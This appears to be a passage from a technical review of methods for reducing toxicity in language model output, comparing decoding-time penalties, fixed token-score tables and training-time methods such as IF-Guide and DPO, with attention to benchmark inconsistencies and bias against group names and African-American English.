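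Zhang and Wan report that their method lowered the probability of toxicity on GPT-2 medium from 0.35 to 0.07, compared with 0.14 for DExperts and 0.24 for GeDi. But their figures for expected maximum toxicity cannot follow the usual definition, because they give 0.81 for unmodified GPT-2. If only 35% of prompts had a continuation scoring 0.5 or more, the average maximum could be at most 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675. Unlike everyone else who has tested unmodified GPT-2, they also found it no more toxic after toxic prompts than after others.

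The human ratings are more reassuring. On a scale from 0 to 2, two annotators per text rated the toxicity of GPT-2 at 0.52, DExperts at 0.16 and MIL-Decoding at 0.09. Fluency fell from 3.76 to 3.25 out of 5, and one of the published failures shows how. After the model had written "if you're not going to do like a", the network gave the likely insult a high toxicity score, and the program chose "rejecter" instead. The problem began a step earlier, with "like a", as it did with "full of" in the earlier example.

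Reward-augmented decoding, which Deng and Raffel published in 2023, trains a separate language model to output a reward for a text and favours candidate tokens with high rewards. The reward model processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse its computations for earlier tokens and process just the new one. A classifier that processes text in both directions has to process the whole text again for every candidate.

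### Using the model's own internal state

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, dispense with the separate reward model. They ran about 2 million of Jigsaw's comments through the language model that was to generate the text and recorded its internal state $h$ at the last token of each. From the average state of the non-toxic comments, $\mu_1$, the average of the toxic ones, $\mu_2$, and the shared covariance $\Sigma$, a formula gives the boundary between the two groups without any step-by-step training:

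$$m(x, w) = \frac{v \cdot (h(x, w) - b)}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1 + \mu_2)$$

The margin $m$ is positive if the text with candidate $w$ lies on the non-toxic side. A softmax over the candidates' margins turns them into shares $\pi$ that add up to 1, and the program adds a multiple of each share to the logit:

$$u_w' = u_w + \beta\,\pi_w$$

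Ko and colleagues call the method SASA and used values of $\beta$ from 10 to 500. Such large values make sense because the shares are small. With 20 candidates, the average share is 0.05. At $\beta = 500$, a candidate whose share is a fifth lower, 0.04, has its logit reduced by 5 relative to a candidate with the average share. With 200 candidates, the average share is 0.005, and a share a fifth lower reduces the logit by only 0.5. The same $\beta$ therefore has less effect when more tokens survive truncation, which happens when the model is less certain.

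Context-dependent scores can penalise words that a sensible fixed table would leave out. After abusive text ending in "I wish you", the model on its own gave "die" a probability of 3%, and SASA reduced this to 0.3%.

Ko and colleagues proved that their formula gives the best compromise at a single step between the expected share and the divergence from the model's own prediction. The earlier proof for a fixed table also applies here, because it doesn't depend on scores being the same in every context. Ko and colleagues point out that reward-augmented decoding uses the same formula, so the proof applies to it too, and the choice between the two methods depends on which has better scores.

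On the challenging prompts with Llama-2-7B, SASA, which scores tokens using the model's internal state, did slightly better than reward-augmented decoding. At $\beta = 500$, SASA lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.87 to 0.426, with a perplexity of 7.20, while reward-augmented decoding reached 0.481 with a perplexity of 7.33. SASA's reduction was larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 0.727 to 0.234. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model trained to behave acceptably separates toxic from harmless text more clearly in its internal state.

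### Threats and swear words

Context-dependent scores reach some kinds of toxicity that a word list misses. In the test by Schick and colleagues, the word ban barely reduced threats, but self-debiasing at $\lambda = 100$ cut them from 16.2% of continuations to 6.7%. The effect of SASA on Llama-2 was even more uneven across types, this time counted over 25 continuations per prompt:

| Type of toxicity | Untouched | SASA, $\beta = 500$ | Reduction |
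|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 25% | 2% | 93% |
| Threats | 31% | 2% | 92% |
| Insults | 76% | 18% | 76% |
| Profanity | 93% | 38% | 59% |

Profanity fell least, though it is the kind of toxicity a word list handles best. Several of the remaining failures that Ko and colleagues print contain a single swear word in an otherwise inoffensive sentence. This explains why adding a word ban to SASA lowered toxicity so much further in the earlier comparison. But the ban also nearly tripled perplexity, which is a serious drawback.

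### How far ahead the scores look

The step-by-step penalty in the "full of" example failed because it did nothing until the model had committed itself. DExperts and GeDi partly avoid this, although neither generates any future text. By Bayes' rule, the ratio that DExperts uses is

$$\frac{p(w \mid x, \text{toxic})}{p(w \mid x, \text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid x, w)}{P(\text{clean} \mid x, w)} \times \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid x)}{P(\text{toxic} \mid x)}$$

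The last factor is the same for every candidate. Jigsaw's raters labelled finished comments, so $P(\text{toxic} \mid x, w)$ is the probability that the finished comment will be toxic. Suppose half of the comments that continue "this whole article is" with "full of" end up toxic, but only a tenth of those that continue with "wrong" do. The odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, so "full of" scores ln 9 = 2.2 higher. At $\alpha = 2$, its penalty is 4.4 larger than that of "wrong", before any rude word has appeared.

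This ability to predict toxic text depends on how well the small models have learned the pattern. They predict what commenters tend to write next, which may differ from what the steered model would write. MIL-Decoding is less able to predict toxic text because it scores only the newest token. SASA classifies unfinished text using a boundary learned from finished texts, so it anticipates an insult only if the model's internal state already reflects that one is likely.

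TRACE, the method by Weng and colleagues described earlier, keeps one fixed weight per token but averages over the continuations that are likely under an imitation of the language model. Its success suggests that some of the benefit people attribute to context-dependent scores comes from looking ahead. Self-debiasing does not look ahead, so it has to assess a word before the rest of the sentence can show that it was harmless. Schick and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest beam search as a partial remedy.

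### What the extra scoring costs

A context-dependent score requires at least one more network run at each step than a lookup in a fixed table. DExperts runs two extra models and GeDi runs one extra model twice, whatever the vocabulary size. Self-debiasing runs the full-sized model one extra time for each kind of toxicity it suppresses, so suppressing six kinds takes seven runs per token. An ordinary classifier has to read the text once for each candidate token, so MIL-Decoding, reward-augmented decoding and SASA score only the most probable ones.

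The table gives generation time as a multiple of the unmodified model's. Krause and colleagues measured it on GPT-2 XL, Liu and colleagues on GPT-2 Large, and Zhang and Wan on GPT-2 medium.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 1.6 | 2.9 | 34 |
| DExperts | – | 3.6 | 40 |
| MIL-Decoding | – | – | 5.6 |
| PPLM | 52 | 270 | 481 |

The extra model's running time doesn't grow with the main model, so the relative slowdown should shrink as the main model gets bigger. This can explain the difference between the first two columns but hardly the third, since GPT-2 medium is only about half the size of GPT-2 Large. Zhang and Wan's unsteered model took 0.012 seconds for 20 tokens, about eight times faster than the larger model in the other test. Perhaps the unsteered model generated many continuations in parallel while the steered versions did not.

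Ko and colleagues timed the two reward-based methods. On GPT-2 Large, reward-augmented decoding took 2.6 times as long as ordinary generation, and SASA took 1.4 times as long. On Llama-2-7B, the factors were 1.9 and 1.07. Their tests did not reuse earlier computations, so the gap may be smaller in normal use.

### Why the published figures don't form a ranking

On GPT-2 Large and the same kind of prompts, DExperts has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.314 in its own paper and 0.201 in the comparison by Ko and colleagues. Perspective had changed in between, and the score of unmodified GPT-2 Large had fallen from 0.527 to 0.327. Ko and colleagues took the figures for most rival methods from the paper on reward-augmented decoding, and they acknowledge that these may come from another version of Perspective. Mixing figures from different sources makes PPLM, at 0.376, look as if it had made GPT-2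 more toxic. When Liu and colleagues scored PPLM and the unmodified model together, PPLM was marginally less toxic.

The perplexity figures have the same problem, though it is less visible. Relative to untouched GPT-2, DExperts raised perplexity by 27% and SASA at full strength raised it by 83%. Yet the comparison lists 32.4 for DExperts and 12.1 for SASA, which suggests that SASA writes much more fluent text. The DExperts figure is the one Liu and colleagues published, and their untouched GPT-2 scored 25.5. In the tests by Ko and colleagues, untouched GPT-2 scored 6.6.

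A somewhat fairer comparison uses settings that cut toxicity by similar proportions:

| Method | Reduction in expected maximum toxicity | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts, $\alpha = 2$ | 40% | 27% |
| SASA, $\beta = 50$ | 42% | 53% |
| Reward-augmented decoding, $\beta = 100$ | 44% | 14% |

DExperts does better than SASA by this measure, although SASA does better on raw perplexity. Using proportions is only a rough correction, because a new version of Perspective may not lower all scores by the same factor.

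The measured effect of self-debiasing varies widely between tests. On the challenging prompts at $\lambda = 100$, it cut toxic continuations by half in the original test with GPT-2 XL, but by less than a fifth when Park and Rudzicz ran it on the smallest GPT-2. The difference in model size could explain that. Ko and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Large and found that 24% of prompts had at least one toxic continuation among 25. This is lower than the 29.5% that Schick and colleagues found with one continuation per prompt, even though generating more continuations can only raise the chance of a toxic one. The two tests used different decoding methods and probably different versions of Perspective, and the published figures aren't enough to determine how much each difference contributed.

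## What a fixed token score misses and whom it affects

A penalty based on a fixed table of token scores misses insults made of ordinary words, suppresses rude words in harmless uses, and reproduces any bias in the labels used to derive them. Most of the evidence comes from tests of word lists, classifiers and other detoxification methods, so it applies to token penalties only to the extent that they work the same way.

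### Insults made of harmless words

"Just talk like a white person" is insulting advice, but none of its words is rude. In *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a program to rewrite such remarks and compared it with CondBERT.

MaRCo is based on BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text. Hallinan and colleagues trained one copy of BART on 1 million non-toxic comments from Jigsaw's collection and another on 100,000 toxic ones. The program hides each token of a sentence in turn, and both copies predict what belongs in the gap. It then measures how far the clean copy's prediction $P^+$ and the toxic copy's prediction $P^-$ differ:

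$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P^+ \,\|\, P^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P^- \,\|\, P^+)$$

Positions where $d_i$ is well above the sentence's average become candidates for editing. The token is hidden when $d_i$ is computed, so "this whole article is crap" and "this whole article is wrong" would get the same value for their last word. A fixed table instead scores each word without considering the rest of the sentence.

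In the second step, an unmodified BART receives the original sentence, and the two copies receive it with the candidate positions masked. The program combines the three models' logits much as DExperts does. The unmodified model tends to repeat the original word, so a word changes only if the copies' predictions differ enough to outweigh that tendency.

Hallinan and colleagues tested the programs on quotations from a blog about microaggressions (everyday slights against members of a minority), posts from a Reddit forum on the same subject, and DynaHate, a set of hateful sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier. The table gives average toxicity according to Perspective and similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

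| Test set | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, CondBERT | Toxicity, MaRCo | Similarity, CondBERT | Similarity, MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions blog | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.964 | 0.954 |
| Reddit forum | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.186 | 0.961 | 0.946 |
| DynaHate | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 0.950 | 0.936 |

The two programs are almost level on these scores, but human judges saw a much larger difference. Across the datasets, they picked MaRCo's rewrite as less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's. Perspective's scores probably don't reflect this difference because it detected little of the toxicity in the originals. The blog's quotations averaged only 0.27, so removing what made them offensive could not lower the score much.

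One test sentence was a joke about picking cotton, an allusion to slavery. CondBERT returned it unchanged, while MaRCo replaced "cotton" with "up". MaRCo's edits can also be crude. It removed the racism from a complaint about "so many black people" by deleting the word "black".

The comparison favours scoring words in context, but the programs also differ in their language models and in how they choose replacements. Hallinan and colleagues did not test MaRCo with a fixed table. CondBERT's failure on "cotton" also happened before the penalty step, because the program never marked the word as rude.

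Word lists do badly at detecting such remarks. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test sentences, some hateful and others harmless but similar in wording. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a public list of offensive words on most of the harmless sentences and on the hateful ones that contain no slur, swear word or open insult. In English, the list missed 60.7% of this hate and flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences. Its average accuracy on the two groups was 43%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. When the researchers restored some very common words they had left out, misses fell to 45.7% but false alarms rose to 70.2%, for an average accuracy of 42%.

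Models that process the whole sentence do better. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, missed 8.6% of the same hate and flagged 26.2% of the harmless sentences. PolyGuard missed only 0.7% but flagged 60.7%. Both were built to judge requests to a chatbot, a slightly different task. Dang and D'Elia point out that the 2025 PAN competition task excluded sarcasm, coded hate and other implicit toxicity, so its rewriting systems provide no evidence here.

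### Rude words in harmless uses

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* criticises vocabulary shifting for ignoring context, and the same objection applies to word lists. Ngo and colleagues point out that lists used to clean training data discard academic and explanatory pages along with abusive ones.

Suppose somebody asks a model to help report bullying, and the text so far is "He called me". If the model gives "stupid" a probability of 60%, the earlier score of 2.11 and a penalty strength of 2 reduce this to about 2%, so the report will probably omit the insult it was meant to record. The same problem would affect a doctor's notes or dialogue in a novel when the right word has a high score.

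Taking context into account does not fully solve the problem. Ngo and colleagues cleaned their training data by having a language model estimate how likely a hateful phrase would be as a continuation of each document. They asked eleven people to label samples. Of the documents the method would have removed, 9.4% were harmful, but another 5.9% explained hateful views or argued against them. Among the documents it would have kept, the shares were 0.7% and 0.8% respectively. The method found harmful text, but for every ten harmful documents it would also have discarded about six that explained or opposed hateful views.

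Röttger and colleagues measured the same confusion in classifiers. The table shows how often two BERT classifiers and two commercial services correctly labelled harmless sentences as non-hateful.

| Harmless use | BERT classifiers | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing for emphasis | 99% and 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Slurs in an unrelated sense | 67% and 70% | 63% | 33% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 40% and 33% | 28% | 19% |
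| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 27% and 33% | 16% | 80% |

SiftNinja behaved much like a list of slurs. It caught half of the hateful sentences that contained a slur and at most 23% of any other kind of hate. It was also the worst of the four systems at recognising harmless uses of slurs, as expected of a fixed score. Swearing for emphasis caused almost no errors, but these systems were judging hate, and a toxicity table made from Jigsaw's comments would still penalise the swear word.

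Even a perfect reading of a sentence can't always settle whether a reclaimed word in it is toxic. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people judge posts containing a slur against a group they belonged to. Agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs studied. The annotators' decisions also depended on whether they assumed that the writer belonged to the group. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgements annotators made when they assumed the writer was an outsider. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, but it shows that members of a group don't share a single judgement that a fixed score could represent.

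A language model may not need to use reclaimed terms. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model has no identity, so it is not safe for it to use these terms even where members of the group that reclaimed them can. They accept that some applications are exceptions. Rewriting is an obvious one, since the original text comes from a person who may well belong to the group.

### Respellings, slang and new endings

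A table made from old comments has no useful score for a word coined later. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* examined the toxic words and phrases in posts about romance games, counting each distinct expression once. Of these expressions, 39.9% on Weibo, a Chinese platform, and 22.8% on Reddit used slang, abbreviations, altered spellings or emoji.

Slang accounted for most of these, at 26.5% on Weibo and 16.2% on Reddit. Disguised spellings made up 5.0% on Weibo and 0.3% on Reddit. Much of the slang consists of ordinary words, such as "salty" for bitter about losing, so adding them to a table would also penalise harmless text such as recipes. The true shares are probably higher, because the analysis began with posts that a detector had already recognised as toxic.

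Some classifiers often miss hateful sentences with disguised spellings. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, two BERT classifiers recognised about 90% of openly hostile sentences, but only 38% to 48% of hateful sentences with spaces inserted into words or digits in place of letters. Perspective's recognition rate fell from 99% to 74% with spaces and 68% with digits. Newer detectors based on large language models have little trouble with such predictable substitutions, according to *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026).

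Penalising a token can make insults that the table doesn't list more likely, because the probability it loses goes to all the other tokens. Suppose "crap" has a probability of 80%, the unlisted spelling "krap" has 1%, and harmless words have 19%. Banning "crap" multiplies the other probabilities by five, so "krap" rises to 5%. Any unlisted synonym would also become more likely.

One remedy is to match a word's stem instead of its exact form. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. Its static ban blocked every token that started with a forbidden stem or was itself the start of one. Applied to "stupid", this rule would block the fragment "st" everywhere. The alternative method let the model finish each word, compared the word's stem with the forbidden ones, and went back to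 choose another token if it matched one.

With Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, 34.0% of descriptions obeyed the rules when the model wasn't given the forbidden words, and 91.2% did when the prompt listed them. Compliance was 96.4% with the check on finished words and 98.5% with the static ban. The check was thus only 2.1 percentage points behind the ban, and it avoided blocking harmless word fragments. It catches new endings and unusual token splits, but it still needs a list of forbidden words, and backtracking takes extra time. Taboo cards are also an easier test than a hostile conversation, where the context makes the forbidden word more likely.

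### The names of groups

Much online abuse targets minorities, so the names of those groups occur often in toxic comments. A table based on counts turns that frequency into a toxicity score. If a group's name occurs 60 times in the toxic text and 20 times in the neutral text, its score is ln(61/21) = 1.07, about half the score of "stupid". At CondBERT's strength of 10, the penalty would make the name about 43,000 times less probable relative to a token with a score of 0.

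The effect on a model's ability to predict text follows directly from the penalty formula. If the next token in a text is $i$, the loss on it becomes

$$-\ln q_i = -\ln p_i + \lambda s_i + \ln Z$$

With no negative scores in the table, $\ln Z$ is zero or negative, and it is close to zero when the model gives penalised tokens little probability. Nearly the full penalty $\lambda s_i$ therefore applies each time a friendly sentence names the group.

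The studies that established the problem did not measure it directly for a fixed table. Welbl and colleagues tested PPLM and the filtering of training data and finished outputs. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested PPLM, GeDi, output filtering and further training on clean text. All these methods depend on toxicity labels, as a learned table does, but their effects may differ in size.

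Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text after removing every document above a certain Perspective score, then measured the models' loss on Wikipedia sentences about various people. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The model trained on unfiltered text predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Before filtering, sentences about Hispanic Americans were easier to predict than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering raised the loss more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group. Filtering therefore created new disparities and widened existing ones.

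Xu and colleagues measured GPT-2 medium's perplexity on non-toxic tweets. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on tweets in the comparison variety, which they call White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity with words like "gay" or "Muslim".

A small rise in loss does not prove that a method is harmless. Welbl and colleagues showed that an output filter that accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ raises the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$. A filter that rejected three quarters of drafts mentioning women and accepted all others would therefore raise the loss per token on a 100-token text about women by at most 0.014.

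### African-American English

A second kind of bias affects dialects. Raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for rudeness, so they label harmless comments in it as toxic. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to classify tweets by African Americans as offensive.

The unfiltered model that Welbl and colleagues trained already did worse on tweets in African-American English, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77 on other tweets, and filtering widened the gap. Only about 0.07% of the unfiltered model's training documents were in the dialect.

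Xu and colleagues found the same with their methods and showed that the effect grows with the strength of the control. Ordinary GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on tweets in African-American English that it had on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. As they increased GeDi's $\omega$, the ratio rose to nearly 400. GeDi is the closest of the tested methods to a token penalty, since it too subtracts a multiple of a score from each logit. If the tokens of one dialect score $\Delta$ higher on average in a fixed table than those of another, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the ratio of their perplexities by $e^{\lambda\Delta}$, leaving aside the normalising term $Z$, so even a small average difference has a serious effect when $\lambda$ is large.

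Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared GPT-2's continuations of 100 tweets with those of the detoxified models. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality was lower after openings in African-American English, and all the detoxified models tended to change the subject. The crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often after these openings as after the others.

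A fixed table would probably damage a dialect's grammar less than GeDi does, because the table has no score for a construction such as a dropped verb. It would still penalise the dialect's distinctive words and spellings if they occur mostly in comments that raters called toxic.

Recent work has mostly repeated this warning. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) says that detoxification can misclassify dialects and suppress legitimate speech about identity. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Xu and colleagues' result as established. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication of DExperts, lists bias against African-American English among the limitations of Perspective, which it used to grade its results. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports a related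 bias in reward models, which score answers when developers train chatbots, but does not test detoxification.

### When the table and the grader share their data

If a penalty and the classifier that grades it are based on the same kind of data, the penalty looks better than it is. Hartmann and colleagues list this circular evaluation among the problems that reliance on Perspective has caused. Vocabulary shifting is a clear example, because Gehman and colleagues used Perspective both to choose the training documents and to grade the output. CondBERT's table and its grader also both derive from Jigsaw's comments.

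Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs contain a listed word, and 70 of those are toxic. Another 60 are toxic but contain no listed word. If the listed words are banned, a grader that detects only those words would show toxic outputs falling from 100 to 0. The true number would fall from 130 to 60, a reduction of 54%, even if every replacement were harmless.

Human ratings show that detoxification works. When Welbl and colleagues had people rate their models' output, average toxicity in those ratings fell broadly in line with Perspective's scores. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In the output of the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further would mean removing more harmless text of this kind.

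Perspective's scores can also show a difference between groups that human ratings do not support. By those scores, the strictly filtered model's probability of toxicity was 0.22 after openings in African-American English and 0.14 after openings in White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

Using a separate classifier helps only if it makes different errors. Welbl and colleagues filtered output with a BERT classifier they trained on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also used. The comparison between MaRCo and CondBERT suggests that human judges are the better check, since they found a clear difference between the two where Perspective's scores showed almost none.

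### Repairing the scores

The simplest repair is to set the scores of group names to zero. Ngo and colleagues similarly removed words such as "Asian" and "Canadian" from a public word list before using it. This weakens detection. Sabadin and colleagues found that their word list caught implicit hate largely through group names, so without them it would miss even more. The repair seems better suited to generation, where a penalty on a group's name suppresses friendly and hostile sentences alike. However, it does nothing for dialects, and somebody has to decide which words count as group names.

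Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, tested a more systematic version. They masked a token in a sentence, had a language model suggest replacements, and recorded how much a toxicity classifier's estimate $f$ changed. The token's score is the average change over all the sentences $s$ that contain it:

$$\text{score}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{s \ni t}\Big[f(s) - \mathbb{E}_{t'}\, f(s \text{ with } t' \text{ in place of } t)\Big]$$

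In one example, replacing "stupid" in an insult to a group lowers the estimated toxicity from 0.92 to 0.05, so "stupid" gets a score of 0.87. Replacing the group's name lowers the estimate only to 0.88, because the sentence is still an insult, so the name gets 0.04. Counting would have scored both words as toxic. In the finished tables, "women" scored at most 0.11, "Muslim" 0.07 and "Black" 0.05.

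The result is a fixed table that largely spares group names, but Madhavan and colleagues used it to train the model further, not to adjust logits during generation. Their models lost less predictive ability on Wikipedia sentences about various groups than those of Welbl and colleagues, but they also removed less toxicity. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity for GPT-2 fell only from 0.770 to 0.732, whereas the strictest filtering by Welbl and colleagues lowered their model's from 0.72 to 0.47. The smaller loss of predictive ability may therefore come partly from a weaker intervention. The scores also inherit any bias in the classifier $f$, and words missing from the data have no score.

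A softer penalty reduces the harm, as the GeDi experiment implies, but it cannot correct the bias in the table of token scores. With the earlier counts, the group's name gets about half the penalty of "stupid" at every strength. A strength of 1 makes the name 2.9 times less probable and "stupid" only 8 times less probable, which is too little to stop the insult in a hostile context. A strict ban on a short list of words that excludes group names could do less harm than a gentle penalty based on biased scores, though none of these studies compared the two.

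Another option is to use the scores to suggest edits and let a person or model that reads the whole sentence decide whether to make them. Dale and colleagues recommended a human editor but did not test this. MaRCo is close to an automatic version, since its language model can restore a word marked in the first step, but its marks don't come from a fixed table of scores.

Better labels would address the cause. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. Xu and colleagues point out that careful labelling costs more, and that methods for training fair classifiers on biased labels were still far from perfect. Ren, Luo and colleagues reduced the differences between groups in language models' toxicity judgements by changing the prompts, without retraining, in *When to Invoke* (2026). Labels from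 a model prompted this way could supply the counts for a new table, but Ren and colleagues tested only the judgements, not a penalty built from them.

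## Suppressing toxic words by changing the model itself

A penalty during generation corrects predictions that the model has already made. Developers can instead change the model's training or its internal calculations so that it gives toxic tokens a low probability from the start. This would make a table of token scores unnecessary if it worked well enough.

### Changing what the model learns

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found in *IF-GUIDE* that removing toxic text from the training data does little to reduce a model's toxicity. They trained Pythia-160M, a small left-to-right model, on a billion tokens of web text. To find the documents that made it toxic, they used influence functions, which estimate how much more probable an output would become if one training example counted slightly more. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output and retraining the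 model reduced toxicity by at most a tenth. Removing half of the documents reduced it by a third but raised perplexity by 21%.

They then scored every token at its place in the training text. For token $j$ of document $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_{ij})$$

Here $\nabla \mathcal{L}(x_{ij})$ is the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the model's parameters, $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of toxic and harmless continuations, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. (The paper's formula for single tokens omits the minus sign in its general definition.) A high score means that training on this token makes toxic continuations more likely relative to harmless ones. Subtracting $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ lowers the scores of tokens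 such as "the", which influence all kinds of text. The same word can score high in one sentence and low in another, unlike in a fixed table.

Coalson and colleagues selected about 2% of the tokens, made up of high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, and reversed the sign of the loss on this set $T$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

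Training now lowers the probability of the selected tokens in their contexts. Deleting the tokens from the training data would only stop training from raising that probability, and the model could still learn to produce them from similar sentences that remain. The table shows the results for a model with a billion parameters, as scored by Detoxify.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity on non-toxic web text |
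|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.811 | 0.360 | 18.7 |
| Documents with listed words removed | 0.621 | 0.294 | 18.5 |
| Documents that Detoxify rates above 0.25 removed | 0.500 | 0.250 | 18.6 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 0.275 | 0.048 | – |
| IF-Guide | 0.160 | 0.076 | 22.2 |
| IF-Guide with reward-augmented decoding | 0.058 | 0.018 | – |

Removing documents using Detoxify, which also graded the outputs, still left far more toxicity than IF-Guide did. This supports the claim that removal is not enough, but neither filter removed exactly the tokens that IF-Guide penalises, so part of its advantage may come from better selection. Detoxify was also used to choose the toxic examples that guided IF-Guide's selection. Across all prompts, toxicity fell from 0.585 to 0.118 as measured by Detoxify, but only from 0.548 to 0.245 as measured by a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity.

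The rise in perplexity is a real loss, because the test text contained nothing toxic. Applying the same objective to models after ordinary training avoided most of this loss. Expected maximum toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

Another option is to rewrite toxic training text politely. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite hateful sentences. As it wrote, their program lowered the logits of tokens favoured by a small model trained on hateful text. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the rewritten sentences. On hostile prompts about minorities, its probability of producing toxic text fell from 0.54 to 0.18.

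They also counted "toxic" word stems in the model's output. The rate fell from 37.9 to 22.6 per thousand tokens on prompts about the kinds of groups that the training text covered, and from 27.6 to 19.2 on prompts about disabled people, whom the training text did not cover. The list of stems is made up of the 50 words most characteristic of the original hateful text. It includes "just", "think" and "like", so the counts don't show how much the use of rude words alone fell.

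This is a weaker test of clean training data than it appears, because GPT-2 XL had already learned from ordinary web text and the fine-tuning used only 640 rewritten texts. The model's output also became less varied after fine-tuning, with about half as many different word pairs relative to its length.

The method still used a token penalty, which it applied while preparing the data. In a version with one rewrite per sentence, GPT-2 XL's probability of toxicity was 0.48 when the rewriting model had only instructions and 0.26 when the program also lowered logits. For LLaMA2-7B, instructions alone achieved most of the reduction, from 0.59 to 0.25. Rewriting can also remove a rude word but keep the insult. In one published example, the program replaced a slur for Jews with "the Jews" but kept the claim that they had taken control.

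### What preference training leaves in place

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

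where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Rearranging the definition of $r$ gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

The trained model therefore multiplies the original probability of each continuation by a factor, much as a penalty on whole texts does. Because the factor applies to a whole continuation, the model can learn to avoid "full of" before "crap" becomes likely. But no finite $r$ reduces a probability to zero. At $r = -3$, an insult keeps 5% of its original probability.

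Yang and colleagues examined how DPO changes the network to reduce toxicity. Training on 24,576 pairs cut toxicity by half or more in all four of their models, for example from 0.496 to 0.241 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each neuron they studied adds its own fixed vector to the model's internal state, multiplied by an activation that depends on the context. According to an earlier explanation, DPO mainly reduces the activations of a few neurons whose vectors point in a toxic direction.

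To test this, Yang and colleagues gave the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model the average activations they had after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network, typically under 1% in Llama and about 17% in Mistral-7B. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the internal state away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity.

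Yang and colleagues matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241 without any training by changing the activations of 55% of Llama's neurons by 1% each, in the direction that reduced toxicity. This lowered a measure of how well the model reproduced Wikipedia sentences from 0.225 to 0.196, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.221.

They conclude that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring them back. Their experiments show that the changes are small but didn't test how easily a disturbance reverses them.

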